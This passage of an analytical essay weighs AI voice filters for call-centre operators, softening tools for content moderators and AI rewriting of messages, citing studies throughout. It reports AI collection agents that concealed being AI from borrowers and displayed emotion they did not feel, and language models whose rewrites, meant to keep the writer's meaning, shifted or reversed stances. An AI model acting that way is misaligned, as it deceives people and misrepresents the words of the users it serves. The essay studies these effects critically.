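The refund call shows how hard the line is to draw. Monolith Law Office, a Japanese firm, explains that a customer can cross it through either an unreasonable demand or an unacceptable manner. SoftBank's guide for employers, *義務化された「カスハラ対策」、企業が行なうべき5つのポイント* (2026; roughly, "five points for companies on the new duty"), notes that legitimate opinions and complaints are not harassment. The refund customer's complaint is legitimate, but his manner may be unacceptable. Yokota (2026), in *Japan's Customer Harassment and Job-Seeker Sexual Harassment*, examines a similar boundary in requests for accommodation, where treating persistence as abuse could do real harm.

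A filter that removes a customer's hostile manner but keeps the demand seems to suit this law well. But SoftBank's guide also tells employers to set up a place for staff to seek help and a procedure for handling incidents. An operator who never hears the shouting has no incident to report, so the employer would need another way to learn of it.

### What anger tells the listener

The psychologist Gerben van Kleef's theory of emotions as social information starts from the idea that people typically become angry when they think someone is to blame for blocking one of their goals. The refund customer may say only that he has called three times, but from his angry voice the operator can infer that the money matters to him, that he is near the limit of what he will put up with, and that he thinks the company has treated him unfairly. Negotiation experiments, in which people often concede more to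 an angry opponent, fit this account.

In van Kleef's theory, emotion also affects listeners through a second route, which includes contagion, by changing how they feel. Which route dominates depends on whether the listener is able and willing to think about what the emotion means, and on whether she considers it appropriate. Anger should therefore inform a rested operator who thinks the caller's anger is justified, and mostly upset an exhausted one who thinks it isn't. This partly supports both sides of the argument, since it explains why anger is worth hearing and why the people who hear the most of it may learn the least from it.

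The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when a company's service declines, customers can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Managers can see from falling revenue that something is wrong, but they need other information, such as complaints, to learn what it is. The customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the company loses its best critics. A customer who calls a third time is still complaining, but his anger is a sign that he may soon leave. A filter that softens his tone keeps the complaint intact but makes it harder for the company to tell how long it has to respond.

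Complaints help in this way only if they reach someone who can change the service, and operators usually can't. Hirschman's argument therefore supports getting the original signal to managers and analysts. It isn't a reason for the operator to hear that signal at full force, unless it can reach them only through her.

### Does anger track seriousness?

The case for keeping anger audible is weaker if angry callers don't have worse problems than other callers, and there is little direct evidence either way. The helpline study in Copenhagen linked hospital admission to worry, not anger. The ambulance control staff in the survey of 48 thought that callers' frustration and anxiety were the most common causes of abuse. If they were right, some abusive callers are frightened by an emergency, which is a reason to take their calls seriously. But this is the staff's impression, and the survey did not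 compare abusive calls with patients' outcomes.

Many serious problems are also reported without anger. Even in Copenhagen, most of the callers who went to hospital had not given the maximum rating for worry. People differ in how readily they show anger, and a polite caller may have a more dangerous fault than an angry one. Das Swain and colleagues cite research that attributes incivility to customers' growing sense of entitlement and a lack of consideration for others, neither of which is related to how serious a problem is.

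If anger gets results, some people will also display it on purpose. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports two randomized field experiments with a loan-collection company, in which AI agents called borrowers who did not know they were dealing with AI. Agents instructed to express positive emotion to slightly late borrowers and negative emotion to repeat offenders outperformed human collectors by 49% to 94%. Agents whose instructions did not suit the case did worse than the humans. The borrowers responded to displeasure that no human collector felt. A customer could likewise display anger on purpose to a call centre, and an operator who escalates every angry call would reward this.

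Anger can still be useful information. In the invented example, the operator gains by hearing tone even though 53% of angry callers have no severe fault. How useful anger is depends on whether it is more common among callers with severe faults, and by how much. A company could measure this by comparing recordings of past calls with what engineers later found.

### Letting staff end the call

Some protections leave what the worker hears unaltered. The simplest is to let her hang up. Asia Business Daily's *Sexual Harassment with Informal Speech, Nitpicking* describes the staged warnings used at Seoul's 120 Dasan call centre. If the abuse continues after a first step, the operator says that she will end the call and that the centre may restrict the caller's access in future. The Korean telecoms company KT has partly automated this with a system that can warn an abusive caller and then cut him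 off, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Hang Up If Abusive" KT Call Manager Strengthens Protection Features for Counselors*. Ziegler (2026), *Japan erlaubt Taxifahrern übergriffige Fahrgäste die Fahrt zu verweigern*, reports that Japanese taxi drivers have been able since 1 December 2026 to order out passengers who harass or threaten them and don't stop.

Ending a call loses whatever the caller would have said next, but everyone knows that it ended and why, so a supervisor can follow up. A warning also gives the caller a chance to calm down and explain the problem, which softening his voice without his knowledge does not. But the operator has to hear the abuse before she can act on it. And a company that ended every angry call would cut off 14 of the 20 callers with severe faults in the example, so the rule has to cover only abuse, not ordinary anger.

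Kim, Murthy and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Workers From Rude Customers to Enhance Organizational Identification*, studied call-centre agents at a multinational insurer in Korea. The longer agents stayed, the less they identified with the company, unless they believed its policies protected them effectively from rude customers. Agents who identify less with their company are more likely to quit. The study measured agents' belief in protection in general, so it supports having a credible policy but doesn't show that a right to hang up is the best one. *Uncivil customers and work family spillover* (2025) found a weaker link between customers' incivility and burnout where staff rated their supervisors' leadership as more ethical.

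Korea has had a law protecting customer-service workers since October 2018, which provides some evidence of what such duties achieve. Kim's *고객응대근로자 보호조치의 효과 분석* (an analysis of the law's effects) compared these workers with others before and after the law took effect, and found that verbal abuse, threats, unwanted sexual attention and humiliating treatment became less common among them relative to the other workers. Kim attributes this to recorded announcements and notices that changed how customers behaved. The Korea Institute for Health and Social Affairs (KIHASA), however, says that the country's protection laws have had little tangible effect and that call-centre operators are still especially vulnerable.

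Announcements also reduce the anger an operator hears, but the caller himself decides to hold back. He knows how he sounds and can put the urgency into words. Kim also found that work-related stress did not change, which is more troubling for the case for filters. If less abuse did not reduce stress, hiding the remaining abuse might not either. The measure may have been too broad to pick up an improvement, though, and the analysis didn't cover tone.

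### An assistant for the operator

Another option is to help the operator cope with what she hears. Das Swain and colleagues built Care-Pilot, an assistant that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, for staff who serve customers by text chat. It summarises the complaint and the customer's behaviour, infers a negative thought the worker may be having, and assists her deep acting by suggesting another way of seeing the situation. For example, it might suggest that a man shouting about lost luggage is frustrated with the airline, not with her. The customer's messages stay on the screen unaltered, so Care-Pilot is an adviser rather than an intermediary.

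First, 143 customer-service representatives rated messages of support without knowing whether Care-Pilot or another representative had written each one. They rated Care-Pilot's messages as more empathetic by about a third of a standard deviation, and the gap was widest on whether a message offered practical help. Then 20 representatives dealt with simulated customers. They rated a conversation with an uncivil customer as less demanding when they had Care-Pilot's emotional support, but the difference was not significant at the usual level (*p* = 0.09). Practice could also explain the difference, because the support always came with the last uncivil customer. Conversations took about twelve minutes with or without the support.

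The screen also had a panel that rated the customer's mood from very negative to very positive, and participants found it less helpful than the suggested reframing. A filter that labels anger can preserve information about it, but the label does little to comfort the person reading it. In this experiment, participants could also see the customer's own words, so the rating added little to what they already knew.

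Care-Pilot also introduces a bias by encouraging the worker to believe that the customer's anger isn't about her. This belief is usually healthy but sometimes false. If she has just given him the wrong advice for the second time, his anger is information about her work, though she can at least reread what he wrote.

Das Swain and colleagues also argue that reducing exposure can work for content moderators but doesn't suit customer service, because incivility there is ambiguous and comes from the person the worker has to help. This is a good objection to deleting or rewriting what customers say. It is a weaker objection to a filter that changes only volume and pitch, though a raised voice can be ambiguous too.

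### Has AI reduced the burden so far?

AI seems to have added to emotional labour in Korean call centres. *S. Korea* (Lee, 2026) reports the results of a Federation of Korean Trade Unions survey of 168 call-centre workers, conducted between September and November 2025. The average number of complaints a day rose 18%, from 8.55 before the centres introduced AI to 10.08 afterwards. Of the workers surveyed, 63.1% had dealt with complaints about the AI systems themselves. While 23.7% had expected AI to improve their working conditions, 60.8% said conditions had become worse.

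The survey is small and comes from a union. Its sample included workers at call centres without AI, but the reported figures don't compare them with workers at centres that use it, so it is unclear how much of the change AI caused. The AI systems in use were also not voice filters. But customers gave a similar account in a separate survey of 706 adults who had used call-centre AI, in which 54.2% were dissatisfied and 18% satisfied. A likely explanation is that automated systems handle the easy requests and pass on the rest, so human operators get a larger share of difficult callers, who have already spent time trying to get help from the automated system.

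Channels that convey less emotion can create new work for staff. For *Digital Emotional Labor*, Cheshin, Glikson and colleagues (2025) observed service centres and interviewed staff who serve customers by text. These workers experienced emotions in a more subdued way, which is also the hope for voice filters. But their replies often seemed robotic, so they had to work to convince customers that they were human.

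Only 1.5% of the Korean operators said that management and workers had discussed introducing AI. The Korea Times describes one operator who had to work out for herself that her company had started using it.

Anger about the phone system also makes tone less useful. Suppose an automated menu angers half of the callers who would otherwise be calm, whether or not they have a severe fault. Out of 100 calls, the operator now hears 65 angry callers, 17 of them with a severe fault, and 35 calm ones, 3 of them with a severe fault. She should still escalate the angry calls and log the calm ones, for a loss of 65 + 3 × 6 = 83, or 0.83 per call. Hearing tone now reduces her loss by 0.17 per call, half as much as before.

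Softening every voice would now lose only 17 escalations per 100 calls and spare her 65 angry callers. This is worthwhile if sparing her one angry caller is worth more than 17/65 = 0.26 escalations, down from 1.13. A voice filter therefore makes far more sense for a company whose own phone system annoys people than for one whose callers are angry about real faults. Fixing the menu would be even better for the first company, but if it softens the calls before anyone counts the angry ones, it may never learn that the menu is to blame.

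## Softened voices and covered content

The case for a voice filter depends on which parts of an angry call it changes. SoftBank began selling SoftVoice in February 2026, nearly five years after development began. It alters a caller's prosody, meaning the pitch, loudness, rhythm and voice quality of speech rather than its words. According to SoftBank, the software analyses features such as pitch and intensity during the call and shifts the aggressive ones towards a calmer tone.

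*SoftBank plans to cancel out angry customer voices using AI* (Edwards, 2024) describes a version of SoftBank's voice-altering software, then still in development, that lowered high, resonant voices and raised deep male ones. The developers had trained it on more than 10,000 samples from ten actors, who performed over 100 phrases in various emotional tones, including yelling and accusation. By the launch they had used 60,000 hours of recorded speech, according to Asia News Network's *Japan's SoftBank launches AI service for call centres* (2026).

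The developers deliberately left a little anger audible so that the operator could still gauge the caller's mood. A customer who shouts and gets a breezy answer will probably shout louder. A filter that removed all the anger would soften the louder shouting too, and the operator would have no sign that her manner was making things worse.

SoftVoice also suppresses background noise, records calls and plays three stages of automated warnings to callers who are abusive or stay on the line too long. Anyone who reviews a recording later will need to know whether it has the customer's real voice. The warnings may help operators more than the softening does. While SoftBank was developing the system, it named abusive language and callers who refuse to hang up as the biggest burdens on operators, and changing the pitch of a voice removes neither. SoftBank's guide for employers lists conduct that may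 count as customer harassment, such as insults, demands that staff kneel in apology, and threats to post about them on social media, all of which a customer can do in a level voice.

### What a 30% cut measures

In SoftBank's tests, SoftVoice lowered a "perceived anger evaluation index" by more than 30% compared with unprocessed audio. The company says its results suggest that the system can reduce operators' stress, but it infers this from the index, which measures how much anger the filter removes from the voice and does not measure stress.

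Her stress might fall by much less than 30% if it comes mainly from insults and long calls, or by more if it comes mainly from sudden shouts and the filter catches them. To find out, SoftBank would have to measure operators' stress with and without the filter, ideally by switching it on for randomly chosen shifts.

A Yomiuri Shimbun report carried by Asia News Network says pilot trials reduced employees' "mental burdens" by over 30%. It doesn't say how this was measured, how many employees took part or what the comparison was. The figure is suspiciously close to the one for the anger index, and may be the same result in looser words. If it is a separate result, it is much more important than the anger index figure. Even then, the softening may not have caused the improvement, because staff in the pilot may also have had the automated warnings and noise suppression.

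SoftBank also found no measurable harm to call quality or call-handling time, but neither measure would reveal a missed fault. The operator in the refund call logged a routine request, which probably took her less time than an escalation would have.

A 30% cut in anger doesn't have to destroy the information in it, though. In the earlier example, 30 of every 100 callers sound angry, and 14 of those have a severe fault. Suppose 15 of the 30 are furious, which an operator would score 9 out of 10 for anger, and 10 of these have a severe fault. The other 15 are annoyed, scoring 6, and 4 of them have a severe fault. Calm callers score 3. If the filter lowers angry callers' scores by 30%, furious callers score 6.3 and annoyed ones 4.2, so the operator can still tell all three groups apart.

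If an operator knows about the filter, she can learn to escalate anyone above about 3.5, and her loss stays at 0.66 per call. If she doesn't know, she keeps her old threshold of 5 and now logs the annoyed callers instead of escalating them. Over 100 calls she makes 15 fewer escalations but misses 4 additional severe faults, which add 6 each, so her loss rises to 0.75 per call. Telling her about the filter would remove the extra loss, whereas it made no difference in the earlier case, where the software made a random half of the angry voices sound calm. Real voices vary within each group, so squeezing the groups closer together will cause some mistakes even by an operator who knows about the filter.

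A SoftBank official told the Yomiuri that it is effective to remove "just the upsetting element" and leave the content unchanged. This works only if the upsetting element isn't informative, but as Edwards points out, anger is sometimes a legitimate response to poor business practices.

### Flattened voices in the laboratory

Lee, Nam and Lee (2024), in *Supporting Interpersonal Emotion Regulation of Call Center Workers via Customer Voice Modulation*, asked listeners about stress. They began by interviewing 12 call-centre workers, all women, with six years' experience on average. Most saw a need for software that controls the volume of callers' voices. One worker said high-pitched voices hurt her ears, and that she normally listens at full volume, which makes a sudden yell worse. Another had had a traumatic experience with a man's very low voice, and felt stressed from the start of any call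 that reminded her of it.

Several workers worried about misreading callers. One said that customers don't always mean to express anger and that the worker's own response sometimes matters, so a system that made emotion harder to read could cause "unnecessary conflicts". Another thought that a system that changes the voice should show the worker what is going on in some other way. Her suggestion resembles the label in the call-centre example, which kept the operator's loss at 0.66.

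An actor played a customer who keeps demanding a service that the company can't provide. The researchers took one clip in which he complained rudely in a neutral tone and one in which he sounded aggressive. They then made three altered versions of each, one with the pitch lowered by 50 hertz, one flattened into a monotone, and one with both changes. Thirteen listeners, 11 of them university students and none with call-centre experience, rated all eight clips on five-point scales.

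With the aggressive voice, listeners reported significantly less stress when the pitch was flat (*p* = 0.006) and when it was both flat and lower (*p* = 0.001). Lee and colleagues report no significant drop from lowering the pitch alone. With the neutral voice, flattening the pitch significantly reduced stress in one test (*p* = 0.02) but not in another (*p* = 0.07). In an angry voice, variation in pitch therefore seems to affect listeners' stress more than how high the pitch is.

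The researchers suggest that a monotone may reduce stress by making the caller sound like a robot, so the listener feels less like she is dealing with a person. This is uncomfortable because workers who hide their feelings already tend to see customers as objects, and a robotic voice could encourage this.

Listeners also rated how positive and agitated the customer seemed, and how positive and agitated they felt themselves. Making the voice flat and lower had the clearest effect on stress in the aggressive clip, but it also moved the customer's apparent emotion furthest from the original. Flattening alone seemed a better compromise, because listeners still judged the aggressive customer's emotion much as they did in the unaltered clip, and the gap between his apparent emotion and their own was the widest of any version. Lee and colleagues interpreted this as weaker emotional contagion.

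That result would be very good news for filters if it held up, because an operator could recognise anger without becoming angry. But listeners also felt significantly less agitated than the customer sounded when they heard the unaltered aggressive clip, and the researchers don't test whether flattening widened the gap.

Self-rated comprehension did not change significantly, although the change for the flattened neutral voice came close to significance (*p* = 0.053). Listeners took no comprehension test, and they heard the same words up to four times, so they could have understood later clips from memory. With 13 listeners, a moderate loss of comprehension could easily go unnoticed.

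Nobody in this experiment had to answer the customer or decide whether to escalate his complaint, but altered voices do affect live conversation. *音声感情プロソディ操作が対話コミュニケーションに及ぼす影響* (roughly, "effects of manipulating vocal emotion on conversation"; Kitamura, 2026) reports two experiments with software that changed speakers' voices as they talked. When the software made a speaker sound more positive, conversations became more enjoyable and, especially in same-sex pairs, the speaker made a better social impression. When it pushed two people's voices in different emotional directions, their impressions of each other shifted and their heart rates changed, mainly in opposite-sex pairs.

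When an AI softens an angry caller's voice, the operator may think better of him. That helps him if she would otherwise have dismissed him as a bully. But it may hurt him if his fury was the only sign that the matter was urgent, because she will think he is reasonable and can wait.

### Hot and cold anger

Some angry people don't raise their voices. In *Extraction of Angry Phone Calls Using Prosody and Dialog Features* (2010), Nomoto, Masataki and colleagues at the Japanese telecoms company NTT distinguish loud "hot" anger from calm "cold" anger. They found that prosody reliably reveals hot anger but not cold anger.

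A filter that works on pitch and loudness will therefore mainly affect hot anger. This is an inference, since Nomoto and colleagues were trying to detect anger, not soften it, but software can do little to quieten a voice that is already quiet. SoftVoice's early training data probably leaned toward hot anger too, because it came from actors performing yells.

Suppose a customer says, slowly and politely, that he has kept a record of every call and will send it to the regulator. The filter leaves his voice more or less unchanged, so it neither protects the operator from him nor removes information about him. But it does change how he compares with a customer who shouts. Without the filter, the shouting customer gets more attention, perhaps more than his problem deserves. The filter makes the operator compare the two mostly by their words, which is better if shouting is a poor guide to severity.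 In the call-centre example shouting is a good guide, so she would be neglecting the caller who needs her more.

Nomoto and colleagues also detected anger from the timing of the two speakers' utterances relative to each other. Adding timing to prosody raised the F-measure, a score that combines how many angry cases a detector finds with how often its detections are correct, by 24.4 points for cold anger and 8.8 for hot anger. A filter that changes only pitch and intensity leaves this timing intact, so an experienced operator might still notice that a caller whose voice has been softened keeps interrupting, although the study tested software, not human listeners.

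When Nomoto and colleagues' method classified whole calls, it found 70% of the angry ones, and 80% of the calls it flagged were angry. These figures allow a fairer test of the label in the call-centre example, which assumed perfect detection. Suppose the company has a detector this good and its errors are unrelated to who has a severe fault. Out of 100 calls, it flags about 26, of which 21 are angry, and misses 9 angry callers.

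Detection errors are much less harmful when the filter leaves alone whatever it doesn't recognise. If the software softens and labels only the voices it flags, the 9 callers it misses still sound angry, so the operator escalates them anyway. Her loss rises from 0.66 to about 0.69 per call because of a few false alarms. If the software flattens every voice and she has only the label to judge by, those 9 end up in the routine pile and her loss is about 0.85.

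### Blurred images

Content moderators, who decide whether to remove posts from online platforms, need protection even more than call-centre operators do. Their work constantly exposes them to abuse, and some develop burnout, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder. Automation has not ended this exposure. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2024 transparency report of the social network X, in which human moderators handled 99.75% of the more than two million hateful posts the platform removed.

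Researchers first tried to protect moderators by altering images. According to Park and colleagues, Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan found in 2019 that moderators who reviewed greyscale or blurred images had more positive emotional responses and did the job as well as before. In 2020 Das and colleagues let moderators reveal blurred content where they needed to, which reduced distress further. A later study extended the idea to video. Accuracy stayed close to normal with blurring and greyscale, and participants found turning the footage into a cartoon effective at reducing negative emotions.

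Images suit this treatment because much of their effect is immediate and sensory. A moderator can often recognise an assault from blurred shapes, without seeing the victim's face. Text is harder to treat, as Park and colleagues point out, because a hateful sentence does harm through its meaning, which the moderator has to understand to judge it. An angry voice is somewhere in between. A shout can startle the operator before she has taken in a word, so a voice filter may bring more relief than a text filter of similar strength, but insults still hurt when spoken quietly.

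### HateBuffer

Park and colleagues designed HateBuffer to do for text what blurring does for images. It covers the target of a hateful comment with a grey box and replaces offensive expressions with milder ones. In one example, a comment blames women for Korea's "downfall". The moderator sees a grey box in place of "women" and "embarrassing moment" in place of "downfall", and can click on either to see the original.

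The researchers recruited 80 people, including 11 former moderators, and divided them into four groups of 20. The control group saw the original comments with targets highlighted and offensive expressions underlined. The second group saw comments with the targets covered, and the third saw comments with the offensive expressions paraphrased. The fourth group had the full system, with both changes and the option to reveal the originals. Everyone judged the same 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful, for a fictional news site. They rated the severity of the hate in each comment from one to five and chose whether to delete it. The acceptable comments also had covers and paraphrases, so participants couldn't use these to tell which comments were hateful.

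The paraphrases were probably better than a working system would produce, because two researchers chose them by hand, which no platform could do for millions of posts. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote ten versions of each comment, the research team discarded any that strayed too far from the original meaning, and the two researchers then picked the best three.

| | Originals | Targets covered | Offence paraphrased | Both, with reveal |
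|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated severity of hateful comments (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Recall (share of hateful comments deleted) | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Mood afterwards (−24 to 24, higher is better) | 1.95 | 2.70 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| Fatigue afterwards (−28 to 54, higher is worse) | 9.05 | 6.20 | 8.35 | 10.50 |
| Minutes taken | 18.1 | 18.1 | 26.1 | 25.2 |

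All three groups with altered text rated the hateful comments as significantly less severe than the control group did. Accuracy hardly changed, and the differences in recall were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.173). With 20 people in each group, though, the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction, and it might be that covering the target lowers accuracy by several points.

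Recall alone overstates how well the groups in the last two columns did. Because exactly half of the comments were hateful, accuracy is the average of the share of hateful comments deleted and the share of acceptable comments kept. The control group therefore deleted about 4% of the acceptable comments by mistake, while the group with the full system deleted about 13%. The second group's additional mistakes offset its additional correct deletions. If these differences are real, altered text made participants more willing to delete comments but no better at telling which ones were hateful. A participant who saw only paraphrases said that she often deleted a comment after "imagining the worst-case scenario".

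HateBuffer also did not make people feel better. The control group's average mood score fell from 12.00 before the task to 1.95 afterwards, and the other groups' scores fell by similar amounts. Everyone was more tired at the end, and the differences between groups were not significant. Park and colleagues had expected an improvement and suggest several reasons why they didn't find one. Participants who read paraphrases took about 40% longer, so they spent more time with hateful material, and they had to work out what the original might have been. The task also took less than half an hour on average, while professional moderators do this for hours every day, so a benefit that builds up slowly would not have appeared.

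Yet 75% of participants agreed that the paraphrasing helped protect their mental wellbeing, and in interviews some said that HateBuffer kept them from absorbing the hateful opinions. They may have been right about effects that the questionnaires didn't capture, but their answers can't replace a comparison with people who didn't have the tool. If SoftVoice's "mental burden" result came from asking operators whether the software helped, it would have the same limitation. HateBuffer's participants also perceived less hostility without feeling measurably better, so SoftBank can't assume that a lower anger index means less stress.

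Covering sometimes hid what a moderator needed to see. The rule covered the "target" of a comment whether it was an ordinary word for a nationality or an ethnic slur, and the grey box looked the same in both cases, even though the choice of word was sometimes the offence itself. When participants who had seen covered or paraphrased comments reviewed their decisions in interviews, they wanted to delete some comments they had kept, often ones with slurs.

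The group that could reveal the originals avoided this mistake more easily, and 85% of its members said that seeing the original expressions helped them moderate. Half of those interviewed revealed originals often, and one said he checked everything because it was his job to judge. Another participant revealed an original expression only twice, because skipping over offensive comments was less stressful. The tool protected him, but he saw little of the information that clicking would have given him.

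The participant who spoke of checking everything also said that he looked at the original expression only when the paraphrase didn't fit the sentences around it. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it meant that smooth paraphrases didn't prompt him to check. A better language model would write smoother paraphrases, so he would check less often, even when the paraphrase was misleading. HateBuffer underlines what it has changed, but a softened voice has no equivalent marking. An operator who wants to hear the original has to ask for it while the customer is still talking, if the software lets her hear it at all.

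Park and colleagues raise a further problem with appeals. A user appealing a deletion will defend the words he wrote, but the moderator may have judged a milder version, so he could argue that she never assessed his comment. The researchers answer that HateBuffer changes the style and keeps the content, so a judgement of the altered comment should reasonably carry over to the original. That is plausible for a decision to delete, since a comment that is hateful in mild words is surely hateful in harsh ones, but much less plausible for a decision to keep, because the harsh words may be what broke the rules.

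### Whether and how much

Participants in the HateBuffer study could sort hateful comments from acceptable ones about as well with altered text as with the original, but they judged the hateful ones to be milder. Softening can distort severity ratings without affecting decisions about deletion because the two tasks need different information. A moderator deciding whether to delete a comment only needs to know which side of a line it falls on, and most softening won't move a vicious comment across that line. Rating its severity requires knowing how far past the line it is, and softening changes that directly.

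The same thing can happen in the call centre. Suppose a filter makes all 30 angry callers sound equally annoyed, so the operator can no longer pick out the 15 who are furious. If she can escalate as many calls as she likes, her loss is still 0.66 per call, because both groups are above the one-in-six threshold and she escalates all 30 either way.

If the company's specialists can take only 15 of every 100 calls, an operator who hears degrees of anger sends them the furious callers and catches 10 of the 20 severe faults, for a loss of 15 + 10 × 6 = 75, or 0.75 per call. An operator who hears only that a caller is angry has to choose 15 of the 30 angry callers at random, so she catches 7 faults on average and her loss is 0.93 per call. Hearing the degree of anger made no difference when specialists were plentiful, but here it reduces the loss by 0.18 per call, so a company that tested the filter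 in a quiet month could easily conclude that it was harmless.

The distortion in moderators' ratings was about a third of a point on a five-point scale. A platform could correct for that if the filter lowered every rating by the same amount and every moderator used it. If only some use it, ratings will depend partly on who reviews a comment. Participants may have correctly rated the milder text they saw. But the rating would still go on the record of the person who wrote the original, and a platform that used ratings to choose between a warning and a ban would be more lenient whenever the moderator had the filter on.

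## Rewriting and summarising messages between people

HateBuffer underlined its paraphrases, so moderators knew which words it had changed. Most AI rewriting is unmarked, so when someone asks a tool to improve a message without changing its meaning, the recipient sees only the rewritten version.

### Same meaning, better wording

Whether a rewrite keeps the meaning depends on what counts as meaning. Suppose the refund customer emails the company instead of calling. He writes, "This is the third time I've asked for my £90 refund, which you promised by 3 March. It's a disgrace. I know you've lost my file, and you owe me compensation." Then he clicks a button to make the email more polite, and it becomes, "I'm writing for the third time about my £90 refund, which you promised by 3 March. I'm a little disappointed, and I wonder whether you've lost my file. I'd be grateful for an update."

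| | Original | Polite rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Factual content | Third request, £90, promised by 3 March | The same |
| Stance | The company owes him compensation | He would like an update |
| Strength of feeling | "It's a disgrace" | "A little disappointed" |
| Certainty | "I know you've lost my file" | "I wonder whether you've lost my file" |

A clerk who pays out refunds needs only the facts, so the rewrite does her no harm. A manager looking for customers who may go to a lawyer needs the other three rows, but she has no reason to ask for the original, because the rewrite looks like the emails that plenty of mildly disappointed people send.

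Unlike the caller whose voice the company's software softened, this customer can read the new version before he sends it, which is a safeguard if people use it. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. They asked 1,501 British adults to each write paragraphs on three political proposals. One of three AI models then wrote a version from the writer's paragraph, from bullet points or only from a rating of how much the writer agreed with the proposal. Writers could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion. They edited it only 23% of the time, and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases.

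About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. On 100-point scales, the AI versions made writers seem 3.7 points less angry, 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions. The distortions were smaller when the model had the writer's full paragraph. They averaged about 5 points across 20 scales when it was told to "rewrite" the paragraph and about 6 when it was told to "improve" it.

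AI editing made the polite complaint sound less certain, but it made these writers sound more certain. A recipient who suspects that AI has edited a message therefore can't assume that the writer is surer, or less sure, than he sounds, because the effect depends on what the writer asked the tool to do.

AI also made writers seem more alike. Those whose own paragraphs sounded unconfident gained about 18 points of apparent confidence, while those who already sounded confident gained fewer than 3. This makes it harder for readers to tell which writers are sure of their facts. The voice filter had a similar effect, making furious and annoyed callers sound more alike.

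Most writers said they did not want AI to make their views seem more extreme. But warning a new group of writers that it tends to do so did not make them edit more or choose the AI version less often. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly help either. Generating several versions and using trained models to pick the one predicted to distort the writer's stance least roughly halved the exaggeration. But writers then preferred the AI version only 49% of the time, down from 59%, probably because the selected versions also made them seem less clear and confident. A company that sells writing tools has little commercial reason to use this method.

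### Edits that lean one way

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, found that language models often shift opinions in one direction when they rewrite people's texts. Random errors would largely cancel out across many writers, but these can add up. The study tested nine models from five families on human-written texts about 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, nuclear energy and Donald Trump. In one task the models turned an argument into a social media post, and in the other they improved an existing post. The models had instructions to keep the user's "voice and meaning".

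The researchers built classifiers that scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), which agreed with human labels on about 87% of the posts and 90% of the arguments. The main analysis left out rewrites that switched sides, since users would probably reject them. Even so, when Google's Gemma 3 12B improved posts, it shifted them towards "in favour" on five of six topics and against atheism on the sixth. The other models' shifts were broadly similar, though some were not statistically significant.

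The rewrites that did change sides show the lean more plainly. These are the rates for Gemma and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the one proprietary model in the study:

| Topic | Gemma: against to in favour | Gemma: in favour to against | Luna: against to in favour | Luna: in favour to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
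| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |

Luna reverses a post's stance much less often than Gemma does, and on atheism it leans slightly the other way. But it turned almost a fifth of the posts against feminism into posts that the classifiers labelled as supporting feminism.

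Some of these reversals are misunderstandings. One person mocked alarm about summer ice and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. A small model from the French company Mistral missed the sarcasm and produced a sincere warning about thinning Arctic ice, with a hashtag calling for climate action. The person would surely notice that change, but might not notice if a lukewarm post became enthusiastic.

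The study's weak point is that classifiers judged the rewrites, with no human readers. Polished posts tend to be upbeat, and a classifier might mistake a cheerful tone for support. As a check, Tsirtsis and colleagues told Gemma to adopt various ideological viewpoints. The scores moved as expected, with Gemma's lean in favour of abortion weakening and then reversing as the viewpoint became more conservative. This suggests that the classifiers detect stance, though it doesn't rule out that tone also affected the scores.

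A model's stated opinions do not reliably predict its edits. The two were only moderately correlated (0.41), and the models expressed positive opinions of atheism but tended to edit posts about it in the opposite direction.

### How small edits add up

Even a small lean could matter if many people use the same tool and influence one another. Tsirtsis and colleagues explore this with a standard model of how opinions spread. Each person starts with an opinion between 0 and 1. In every round, her new opinion is a weighted average of her starting opinion, with weight *λ* (her stubbornness), and the opinions she perceives in other people's messages, with weight 1 − *λ*.

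The AI changes what she perceives. If someone holds opinion *x*, the message that reaches others expresses

*mx* + (1 − *m*)*v*,

where *v* is the opinion towards which the AI pulls every message, and *m* is the share of the writer's own opinion that survives. An opinion equal to *v* passes through unchanged.

Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, with *λ* = 0.2, *m* = 0.9 and *v* = 0.8. The first messages express 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53, so one edit moves a message by 0.03. After reading these messages, everyone's opinion is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.53 = 0.524. They write their next messages from 0.524 instead of 0.5, the AI pulls those towards 0.8 as well, and opinions rise to 0.541. They stop moving when

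*x* = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9*x* + 0.08),

which gives *x* ≈ 0.586. The average opinion has moved by about 0.086, nearly three times as far as a single edit moves a message.

More generally, if everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others, the long-run shift is the average one-off shift multiplied by

(1 − *λ*) / (*λ* + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*)).

Here the multiplier is 0.8/0.28, or about 2.9. Whether the network amplifies the bias depends on how stubborn people are. With *λ* = 0.6, the multiplier is 0.625 and opinions move by 0.019, which is less than one edit moves a message. When *m* is 0.9, the network amplifies the bias only if people give their starting opinions less than about 47% of the weight.

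The researchers also ran simulations on real networks, including one of about 80,000 Twitter users, with editing patterns estimated from Gemma's rewrites. With 60% of users relying on the AI, the long-run shift in opinion on abortion was up to 8.9 times the average one-off bias. The simulations assume that the AI edits every message from those users and that readers take each message at face value.

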